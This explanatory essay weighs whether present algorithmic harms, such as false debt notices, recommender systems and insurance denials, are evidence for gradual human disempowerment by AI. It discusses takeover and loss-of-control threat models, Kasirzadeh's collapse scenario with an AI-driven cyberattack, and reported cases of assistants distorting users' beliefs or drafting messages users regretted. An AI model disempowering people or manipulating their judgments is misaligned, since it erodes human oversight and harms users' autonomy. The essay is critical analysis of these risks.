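# Do present-day algorithmic harms show that humanity is losing control to AI?

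## What is the disempowerment argument, and which present harms are cited for it?

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025. They argue that firms, governments and audiences could each hand work to AI for ordinary reasons such as price and speed, and that people as a whole could end up with little say over what happens to them. Most earlier writing on catastrophic risk from AI had described a faster process, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and seizes power.

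The disempowerment argument is about the future, but much of the discussion around it concerns the present. Software already ranks what people read and scores their applications, and some of it has harmed them. Several writers treat such experience as the first stage of disempowerment. Whether they are justified depends first on what the argument claims.

### The six claims

The case that Kulveit and colleagues make, the disempowerment argument for short, runs as follows.

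1. Economies, states and other large societal systems are at present fairly well aligned with people, in the sense that they mostly reward and produce outcomes that people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep these systems aligned. People act on them explicitly, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to run, and this need gives people an implicit influence.
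3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did and so make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying for rules that favour more automation, so trouble in the economy becomes trouble in the state.
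6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. This would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects that could include extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues' opening claim requires only that existing institutions have some alignment with people's interests that could be lost. They do not claim that these institutions are just or satisfy everyone. So if an agency treated its clients badly for decades before it bought any software, its bad treatment of them afterwards is poor evidence of what AI does to institutions.

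The argument rests mainly on implicit influence, which people have because institutions need them, even if they don't intend to steer anything. A government funded by income tax needs people to work, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. An army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a firm needs staff, who might resign or talk to a journalist. The version of the paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, says that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares such states with today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for revenue. The comparison is useful but loose. Norway was a democracy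 before it found oil and has stayed one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of fiscal dependence, at least for some decades.

Explicit influence probably also depends on the implicit kind. A government that ignores an election result risks strikes, unpaid taxes and police who stay at home. Without those risks, people may still vote, but their votes may count for less. The argument is therefore consistent with elections continuing and consumers still choosing where to shop.

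In this argument, competition would push people out. CBS News illustrates it with an imaginary Hammer Co., whose owner likes her workers. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must buy robots too or close down. On this account, generals face the same pressure when their enemies let machines make battlefield decisions. The story involves no malice or malfunction. Jay Chooi, who runs Robocurve, a company that tracks the capabilities of AI-driven robots, told CBS News that AI could take over "just by continuing to do what it's supposed to do". This fits poorly with the use of present harms as evidence, because the best-known ones, including false debt notices, came from systems that did their job badly.

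*Position* argues that people could notice disempowerment and still struggle to stop it, because resistance in one domain meets pressure from the others. For example, citizens might use the state to protect human jobs, while the companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to sway the state and public opinion. It adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough.

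Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this answer inadequate in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that every feedback loop in the scenario reinforces the danger, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In his view, many historical trends have reversed because people interpreted what was happening to them and organised against it. The objection is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose ways of slowing the process. But they mainly describe economic pressure wearing resistance down, and they don't estimate how much resistance would be enough. How often people succeed in correcting automated systems today is therefore an open question that bears on the argument.

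Jedlička also cites the 2025 paper's phrase "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" as a sign that the scenario is an extrapolation. If so, the forecast is only as reliable as its account of current trends.

### Two ways of being disempowered

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end states. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even be richer than they are now, but lose their influence. They might, for example, live comfortably on payments from an automated economy whose terms they cannot change. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. The same population could reach this state later if machines outbid it for land and energy. *Position* argues that the worse outcome is to be feared because human flourishing takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people without influence could not hold on to that share.

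The distinction makes the process hard to observe. Relative disempowerment could advance while incomes rise and complaints fall, because an AI-run service might treat its clients very well. Counting injuries would not detect it in that case. Bad software could also hurt many people in a country whose voters and courts keep all of their power.

### Harms, tools and agents

An algorithmic harm is damage to identifiable people's interests that an automated system contributed to. For example, a health insurer's software may wrongly reject a claim, so that the patient pays for the operation herself. People usually contribute too, by choosing the software, setting its thresholds and deciding how to handle appeals.

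The system behind such a harm is often a narrow tool that does one fixed task and cannot take over the work around it. For example, a social network's ranking software, which most people encounter daily, predicts which posts a user is likely to react to and puts those at the top. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* describes such algorithms as "simple to understand" in principle, even though companies keep some of the details to themselves. The algorithms may have large effects on public life, but they cannot sell the advertising or run the company.

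A general agent pursues goals over many steps and can do many kinds of work that people now do. For example, a digital assistant asked to arrange a family holiday compares flights, pays for them, writes to the hotel and enters the dates in a calendar, and can start on the household accounts the next morning. The assistants that CBS News names as products of this wave include Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. The difference between general agents and other software is one of degree. A chatbot that only gives advice can help with almost any subject but leaves the acting to its user, so it falls between the ranking software and the holiday planner. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, includes whether an AI is "handling one task or many" among the signs to watch over time.

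The difference between automating one task and automating almost all of them is central to the disempowerment argument. *Position* locates the danger in machines that outperform people at almost all societal functions, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. An office that automates one step still depends on people for the rest.

### How present cases enter the discussion

The 2025 paper cites few present cases, mainly recommendation algorithms and "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became notorious in February 2023 when it declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose. Kulveit and colleagues say Sydney did little actual harm. The paper's six claims don't depend on either example, because they rest on reasoning about incentives and not on a record of damage. A related view, that many lesser harms accumulate until society collapses, depends far more on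 such a record.

Others have since put more weight on present harms. Roose warns of "machine drift", in which people hand over daily choices to apps without noticing. The Ethics Centre's *Do algorithms spell doom for humanity* quotes him calling it "the first step in losing our autonomy". As evidence, he cites apps choosing people's routes to work and the songs they listen to. These examples concern individual autonomy, and people who leave such choices to apps could still vote their government out.

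CBS News opens with the steady release of new assistants and reports that, to some researchers, "this is the beginning of a treacherous path for humankind", one that ends with people merely approving what machines have decided. The article infers where society is heading from the existence and marketing of these products. This argument cites no harm, and the article says the assistants sound "harmless". It connects the product launches to the danger through the Hammer Co. story, which assumes machines that outdo people at every task.

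*A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, an essay that draws directly on the 2025 paper, reports that AI agents cut audits at AES, an American power company, from fourteen days to one hour. It concludes, "We are beginning to remove the structural necessity of the auditor." But the speed of one process in one firm doesn't establish a change in how much an institution needs people. By the essay's own description, AI handles half of the workload, a person stays in the loop for the other half, and output doubles. This is equally consistent with a future without auditors and one in which the same auditors check twice as many accounts. The essay also cites Stanford research on "weak links", tasks that resist automation and hold back the rest, which suggests a slower change than its remark about the auditor does. Even so, this is more relevant evidence than most scandals provide, because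 it concerns the replacement of human work, which is what the six claims are about.

The most careful data in this discussion come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic whose team included two of the 2025 authors, Douglas and David Duvenaud. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Since the researchers could seldom observe what users did afterwards, they mostly rated the potential for such effects. Severe potential for a distorted view of reality, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers also found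 some actual cases, in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Another essay, *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, reads these findings as "a quiet but profound erosion of autonomy" and asks what a civilisation can survive. It presents the study as showing what months of use do to the mind, but privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone over months. They did find that moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback, but they say a change in who sends feedback might explain this. The essay therefore extends a mostly potential effect, found in a small share of conversations, to users in general and then to civilisation.

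The researchers are more cautious about that last step. They describe the scenario in the 2025 paper as "more permanent, structural, and pervasive" than anything they measured. They say only that economically and culturally important work could drift from human values if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from those values and still outcompete people who work alone. Another of their findings is more relevant to the argument. Users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to the average conversation, so a company that trains its assistant on such approval may be rewarding what its users would later regret. That would be a small, present-day example of how AI can follow bad incentives more effectively.

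Other writers treat disempowerment as hypothetical. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that an OpenAI employee adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a hypothetical "company that can do almost everything without human labor" and works out what would follow if such companies spread. Boudreaux writes of a threshold that people "would reach" once AI has shaped all the options before them. Neither writer needs a present harm to make the argument or offers one as proof.

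People who argue from present harms to a coming loss of control can make four mistakes. They may choose cases because they went badly, and so overlook systems that did no comparable damage or that someone stopped in time. They may count injuries without counting the decisions in which an injury could have happened, which makes a rare harm look common. After showing that a system hurt people, they may assume that people can no longer contest it or shut it down through their courts and parliaments. And they may apply a lesson from narrow tools to general agents, although the two differ in the capacity the disempowerment argument depends on, which is the ability to take over the surrounding work.

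## When does a present harm count as evidence for a future loss of control?

A present harm supports the disempowerment argument only if harms like it are more likely in a world heading for disempowerment than in one that is not. Many harms are consistent with the argument but don't meet this condition. Suppose a welfare agency's software sends thousands of people false debt notices. Someone who accepts the argument could say she expected something like this, but so could a sceptic who thinks governments have always bought bad software and later corrected the worst of it. Even if the notices do serious harm, they give neither person a reason to change her mind.

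### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The word "likelihood" causes confusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls the choice of term "unfortunate". A likelihood is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which people easily mistake for the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For example, most people with pneumonia cough, though pneumonia is rare among people who cough.

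Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* includes a version in odds, which keeps the arithmetic short:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

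The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives the disempowerment argument a 20% chance of being right. She thinks a large scandal over government software within five years has a 95% chance of happening if the argument is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong. When the scandal happens, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264 and her probability from 20% to about 21%.

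Now suppose she hears that a parliament has voted to withdraw an automated system, but the agency cannot comply because nobody left on its staff knows how to do the work without it. She gives such an event a 60% chance of happening within five years if the argument is right and a 15% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 1 and her probability to 50%. Because a likelihood ratio does not measure how bad an event is, the failed withdrawal can have a ratio of 4 even if it has hurt nobody yet and the scandal ruined families.

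The same numbers determine what she should think if no scandal comes. Five years without one would have a 5% chance if the argument is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, so her odds would halve and her probability would fall to about 11%. She cannot count both scandals and their absence as signs of disempowerment. She may be tempted to, because prosperity could mask relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. If disempowerment is more likely to take that form, scandals are no more probable under the argument than without it, and she should lower the 95%.

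The reader can multiply her odds by 95/90 for each scandal only if the scandals are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that one does not make the next more likely. If they are, ten scandals would bring her to about 30%, twenty-six to 50%, and a hundred to 98%. But failures at ten agencies that bought the same faulty program are not independent. Once the program has failed at one agency, she should expect the other nine failures whether or not the argument is right. The ten together are then about as strong evidence as one, and she should stay near 21%. If ten scandals had partly separate causes, her estimate should fall between 21% and 30%, and lower still if she heard of them from a writer who had gone looking for scandals.

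Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, concede that such probabilities "cannot be unambiguously specified" in qualitative social science, but they still recommend writing numbers down, partly because this makes it easier to see where two people disagree. A believer and a sceptic who disagree about the false debt notices might find that they accept both the 95% and the 90%. In that case they disagree about the prior, and more scandals will not settle the disagreement.

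### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem when they try to work out what a foreign government intends. Richards Heuer set out a procedure for them in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He observes that most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and then check whether the information supports it. Usually it does, and they stop without noticing that most of the same information would also support other explanations.

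Heuer's remedy is a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps her judge which hypothesis is more likely. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can tell little about which illness he has, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer advises analysts to remove evidence without diagnostic value from the table before drawing any conclusion.

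His worked example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In the fictional evidence he supplies, Saddam Hussein's public statement on the matter counts for nothing, since he might say one thing and do another. An increase in radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents is much duller than the statement, but it does count because it is more likely if Iraq is planning an attack.

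Evidence on this question has to be compared against at least three possibilities. AI may bring a lasting loss of human influence. It may do a good deal of damage at first, until laws and institutions catch up with it. Or it may change little, so that the same agencies go on making the same mistakes with newer software. False debt notices fit all three. The faster audits at the power company AES fit the first two better than the third, so they are evidence that AI changes how work gets done. But they don't show whether the result will be lasting disempowerment or a rough period of adjustment, which is what most of the dispute is about.

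This reasoning has a basis in Bayesian logic, where evidence supports a hypothesis "by undermining its competitors", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. A harm can therefore match the disempowerment argument in every detail and still not support it, if the competing hypotheses match just as well. But Heuer also distinguishes unproven hypotheses from refuted ones, and he tells analysts to keep considering the unproven ones. So the fact that scandals are weak evidence for the disempowerment argument is no reason to reject it.

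### Four kinds of test

Political scientists use a related set of tests in process tracing, which examines evidence within a single case to find out what caused what. Stephen Van Evera, who devised the tests, sorts predictions by two qualities in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*. A prediction is certain to the extent that it follows unequivocally from the theory, which means it has a high probability if the theory is true. It is unique to the extent that it follows from no other known theory, which means it has a low probability if the theory is false.

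A straw-in-the-wind test has little certainty or uniqueness. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) takes its example from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears at night and the dog by the stable stays silent. The silence suggests that the dog knew the visitor but does not prove it. A hoop test is certain but not unique. A murder suspect who was out of town on the day of the crime is innocent, but being in town does not prove guilt, since thousands of others were there too. A smoking-gun test is unique but not certain. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is very probably guilty, but many murderers are never seen with one. A doubly decisive test is both certain and unique. If a bank's camera records the robbers' faces, the footage convicts some suspects and clears the rest.

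The table translates the tests into likelihood ratios. The percentages in it are again invented, and each row starts from a belief of 20%.

| Test | Chance of passing if the theory is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 99% | 80% | 24% | 1% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
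| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 96% | under 1% |

Given the earlier numbers, the software scandal resembles a weak hoop test, because its absence would count against a future loss of control more than its presence counts for one. The failed withdrawal falls between a straw-in-the-wind test and a smoking-gun test.

Collier warns against applying the labels rigidly, because the strength of a clue depends on what the investigator already believes. In "Silver Blaze", the victim died of a savage blow, and one suspect is a timid man. An investigator who is sure that timid men never strike such blows can eliminate him, but one who thinks it merely unlikely has only a straw in the wind. How much the failed withdrawal proves also depends on prior beliefs. Long before anyone worried about AI, government offices depended on old programs that few people could maintain. The more common this was, the higher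 the 15% should be, and the less the failed withdrawal would prove.

In a note added in 2019, Collier also points out that more than one rival explanation can be true. Careless administration is the obvious rival explanation for a scandal, but a country could have careless administration and also be losing control to AI. Showing that an agency was careless therefore does not refute the disempowerment argument. The reader's 90% has to cover all the futures without disempowerment, including the many in which agencies are careless.

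Van Evera concedes that most of social scientists' predictions are straws in the wind, but several independent ones can still add up to a strong case. Holmes solves his mystery largely by elimination. He rules out two suspects with hoop tests, and a few weaker clues then point to the horse, which had kicked its trainer. A defender of the disempowerment argument could do the same, but she would have to work as hard on the rival explanations as on her own.

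### Three routes from harm to catastrophe

Someone who cites a present harm as a warning may mean that it is an early instance of disempowerment, that it demonstrates a mechanism by which disempowerment would happen, or that it adds to accumulated harm that will eventually become too great. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A present harm would be an early instance of losing control to AI if people had permanently lost influence because AI took over their role in an institution. If an insurer's software wrongly rejects a patient's claim and she wins her appeal a month later, she has been harmed but has not permanently lost influence. A town that dismissed its planners and now accepts whatever plan its software produces, because nobody else can draw one up, comes much closer. But the town may be able to hire planners again, and other towns may have kept theirs. A few early instances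 would show that such losses can happen, but showing that they are widespread and permanent would require separate evidence.

A harm demonstrates a mechanism if it shows that one of the causal links in the argument works in practice. Van Evera illustrates the value of such evidence with the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. In one version, the impact sprayed the globe with molten rock and set off fires whose smoke blocked the sun. If that happened, there should be soot in sediment of the right age all over the world. Worldwide soot would be better evidence for the theory than the dinosaurs' bones are, because it fits few theories of the extinction and the bones fit all of them.

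Some links in the disempowerment argument could leave traces of this kind. Users' approval of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged is one such trace, since it bears on the claim about bad incentives. But this evidence supports only one link. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an argument needs five independent links, each with a 70% chance of holding. The whole argument then has about a 17% chance of holding. Evidence that raises one link to 95% raises the whole to about 23%, because the other four links remain as doubtful as before. This is still a real gain, and a larger one than the software scandal provides.

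A writer who argues that a present harm will lead to a future loss of control has to explain the steps between them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from current AI systems to a catastrophic threat. Chin also separates dangers that arise because a system is competent from those that arise because it fails. The disempowerment argument is mostly about dangers from competence, so harm caused by a program that miscalculates is evidence of a different problem.

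### The accumulation of harms

A harm might also matter because it adds to many others. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University defends a theory of this kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

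In her account, different AI systems first cause local disruptions, which may be minor. These spread along particular connections, for instance from financial markets to employment, and amplify disruptions from other systems. As the damage mounts, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the existing trouble than to be absorbed. At that point a fairly modest shock could be enough.

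Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, false videos have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy at home cannot organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

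Kasirzadeh describes a process that runs through visible damage and ends in collapse, while the process Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen in peace and prosperity. Present harms are more relevant to her theory, because in it they are part of the cause. But evidence for her theory is not automatically evidence for the disempowerment argument, because a society might collapse while people were still fully in charge of it.

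She says that not all social risks have existential implications, and she builds her scenario from those that could significantly damage whole systems. Mass unemployment and attacks on power grids clearly qualify, but a wrongly refused insurance claim probably doesn't, unless refusals become so common that people stop trusting insurers or courts. The scenario is also a thought experiment, which helps readers imagine a sequence of events but doesn't estimate how probable it is.

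Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. She replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 turned from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows that harm can spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is real and calls for better monitoring, with early warnings and critical thresholds. She leaves the values of those thresholds to later work, so her theory does not yet specify how much harm is too much.

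### Whether the total keeps growing

She compares the build-up with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the sum changes the climate. The comparison is apt, and it shows that the theory depends on harms lasting long enough to accumulate. Carbon dioxide accumulates because much of it stays in the air for centuries. Soot falls out within days or weeks, so a town with a constant number of chimneys has a constant amount of soot above it.

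Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI causes 100 new harms every year, and that courts, regulators and companies repair 20% of the harms outstanding at the start of each year. If there are none at first, there are 100 unrepaired harms after one year, 180 after two, and 244 after three. The total grows more slowly each year, because a larger total means more repairs. It reaches about 446 after ten years and levels off at 500, where yearly repairs equal the 100 new harms. A list of every harm over fifty years would have 5,000 entries, but the number unrepaired would hardly have changed since the second decade.

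Doubling the rate of new harms or halving the repair rate would raise the total from 500 to 1,000. The total would keep rising if new harms increased every year, but constant harm with constant repair never produces a collapse.

In Kasirzadeh's theory, interacting harms lower the rate at which society can repair them. For example, fabricated evidence slows courts, and a public that trusts nobody will not support a regulator. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios omit corrective feedback, but Kasirzadeh's diagram does include local recoveries during the decline. She claims that these recoveries become less and less adequate.

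The model can include this too if the repair rate starts at 20% and falls by one percentage point for every 150 unrepaired harms. The total now levels off at about 634, which is not much worse than before. But if the total passes about 2,366, repair becomes so weak that it removes fewer than 100 harms a year, and the total grows without limit. A society could stay at 634 for decades without visible deterioration, and then a single year with 1,800 extra harms would push it past 2,366. Kasirzadeh describes this pattern of a threshold and a trigger. If the repair rate falls twice as fast, by a point for every 75 harms, the total never levels off, even without a trigger.

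All three versions have 100 new harms a year, so that number is equally likely in the society that stabilises and the one that collapses (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). Each new harm adds to the total, but someone who expected 100 this year and hears of 100 learns nothing about how the total will change over time, whereas she would learn something from the repair rate.

The model wrongly treats all harms as equal, and it ignores harms that nobody can repair, such as deaths. Irreparable harms can accumulate without a loss of control, as road deaths have for more than a century while governments kept their ability to set speed limits. The important harms for Kasirzadeh's theory are those that damage the means of repairing harm, whether or not their victims are compensated.

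To measure repair, researchers would have to follow harms over time. For the harms that began in a given year, they could record how many had led to a repayment, a court ruling or the withdrawal of the system after one, two and five years. If each year's harms took longer to correct than harms of similar size and kind from the year before, repair would be weakening. That would not yet confirm the theory, because a court with a fixed number of judges also falls behind when it receives more cases, and a government can solve that problem by appointing more judges.

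The theory's distinctive claim is that harm in one area weakens repair in another. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models of this feedback and check them against historical data, and that the early warning signals remain an open question. Comparing regions could provide one check. Suppose fabricated videos spread widely in some regions of a country but not in others. If the theory is right, the affected regions should then become slower at correcting unrelated harms, such as errors in hospital software, while the others keep their earlier pace. If both groups slow down equally, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a cut in the national budget for courts.

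## How does the choice of well-known cases distort the picture?

People can only cite the harms they have heard of, and most harms never become widely known. Somebody has to notice the damage, connect it to software and interest a journalist, a regulator or a court. Otherwise, even a harm that affects many people goes uncited.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, divide the path from an AI harm to a public incident database into six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. These databases are catalogues of AI harms drawn mostly from news reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit articles and editors to check them, held 1,460 incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models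 to sort news stories, and that monitor held 9,218.

### Six filters

One of their examples of a harm that disappears is a credit-scoring model that marks down the residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The harm is hard to detect because each applicant sees only her own refusal, and only someone who can compare postcodes can see the pattern. It is also hard to attribute, because she may blame her income or the bank clerk. The bank may not keep the scores, and if it does, it has little reason to disclose them and no applicant can afford the lawyer who might force it to. A local newspaper might still run the story, but the database's editors may never see it. The event must also fit the database's definition of an incident. A third catalogue, AIAAIC, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, a description that hardly fits a scoring rule that has run for years.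 In the example, the bank eventually replaces the model and nobody ever names the problem.

When a chatbot insults an American user, the case passes the same filters in an afternoon. The user's screenshot shows the harm, identifies the AI and serves as the record, and once it spreads online, the company issues a statement in English. Fatal crashes of driverless cars also pass easily, because a regulator investigates them. Mengesha and colleagues place biased algorithms exposed by lawsuits somewhere in between.

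The biases multiply across filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm must pass six filters to reach the database, and that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each filter while another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database and about 1.6% of the second. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 of the first for every one of the second.

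### What the databases contain

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of these catalogues as they stood in May 2024. The United States accounted for 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, while India, which has four times as many people, accounted for 2.3%. The AI Incident Database had taken more reports from the *Guardian* than from any other outlet, followed by the *Verge* and the *New York Times*. Four named people had submitted about half of its incidents, so its contents partly depend on what those four happened to read.

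Even the number of entries can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Yet they estimated from OpenAI's published figures that chatbots had responded this way in millions of conversations each year. The monitor's count was therefore higher than the number of separate cases in the news, and it left out nearly all of the conversations. Judging whether chatbots became more dangerous per conversation would also require knowing how much people used them.

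Collections of reported incidents are least likely to include slow harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warn that harms without a single triggering event are unlikely to be among them. They also suspect that the press over-reports sensational subjects such as deepfakes and that people hide their unauthorized use of AI at work. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same weakness, since a child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot seldom produces a reportable event. None of its incidents includes a child's own account. According to the paper, one product can also generate many incidents, so the entries are not independent pieces of evidence.

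Gradual disempowerment would fail almost every filter. Accounting firms might, for example, stop training juniors because software does their work, and after fifteen years hardly anyone would be able to check the software. The harm would have no date, nobody would file a complaint, and each firm's decision would look like ordinary budgeting. An editor who heard of it could reasonably say that no incident had occurred.

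The closest category in recent research is the centralisation of power. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them to the risk disclosures of companies that file with the American securities regulator. Only 40 of the 1,901 concerned the centralisation of power. The companies had reported just 33 of the incidents, and journalists, litigants and other outsiders had reported the rest.

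The databases can't establish gradual disempowerment or rule it out. Power can become concentrated without any event that a newspaper would call an incident, so the 40 don't show that AI seldom concentrates power. Nor are the other 1,861 enough to show disempowerment, because news-based databases would fill up with acute harms even if people kept their influence.

### Ease of recall

Most people who worry about AI have never opened an incident database and rely on what they remember. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Availability* (1973) that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which is called the availability heuristic. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of an English word. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin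 with K are much easier to think of than words like "acknowledge", and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to famous scandals. They read out lists of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

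News coverage also makes some incidents easier to remember. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that incidents had between one and 58 reports each. A reader is far more likely to remember the incident with 58 reports, although it is still one incident. The heuristic usually works well because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an incident memorable, such as a sympathetic victim or a villainous company.

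### Choosing cases by how they ended

Even careful researchers who don't rely on memory can choose the wrong cases, as the political scientist Barbara Geddes explained in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars had studied a few developing economies that grew fast, including South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, and noticed that their governments kept trade unions weak. Some concluded that repressing labour helps a poor country grow. When Geddes compared a much wider range of developing countries, she found almost no relationship between repression and growth, because many countries whose governments repressed unions had grown little.

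Geddes calls this selection on the dependent variable, or selection on the outcome. A scholar who looks only at successes can learn what they have in common, but not whether failures share it. Likewise, researchers who study only systems that collapsed will find warning signs that also occur in systems that survived.

Suppose a writer collects ten scandals over automated welfare decisions and finds that in all ten the agency had cut staff and trusted the software too much. She proposes that automation erodes human oversight until nobody is in charge. To test this, she would need to look at agencies that bought similar software and had no scandal. If most of them had also cut staff, the cuts would not explain the scandals. She would also need to look at projects that officials cancelled after a bad trial. These are direct evidence of people keeping control, but hardly anyone writes about them.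 Her ten cases may still show how such failures happen, but not how often they do.

### The 90% error rate

A statistic from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, combines several of these problems. The insurer's subsidiary naviHealth made nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families of two dead patients sued in November 2023. They alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the insurer was using nH Predict to refuse care to elderly people despite knowing that it had a "90% error rate". Many readers will take this to mean that the program is wrong nine times out of ten.

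The number comes from appeals. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that over 90% of denials "are reversed" through the insurer's internal appeal process or by federal administrative law judges, and treats this as proof that the program is inaccurate. It makes the claim "upon information and belief", a legal formula for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the claim and suggests that the figure relates to Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market. These plans are the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

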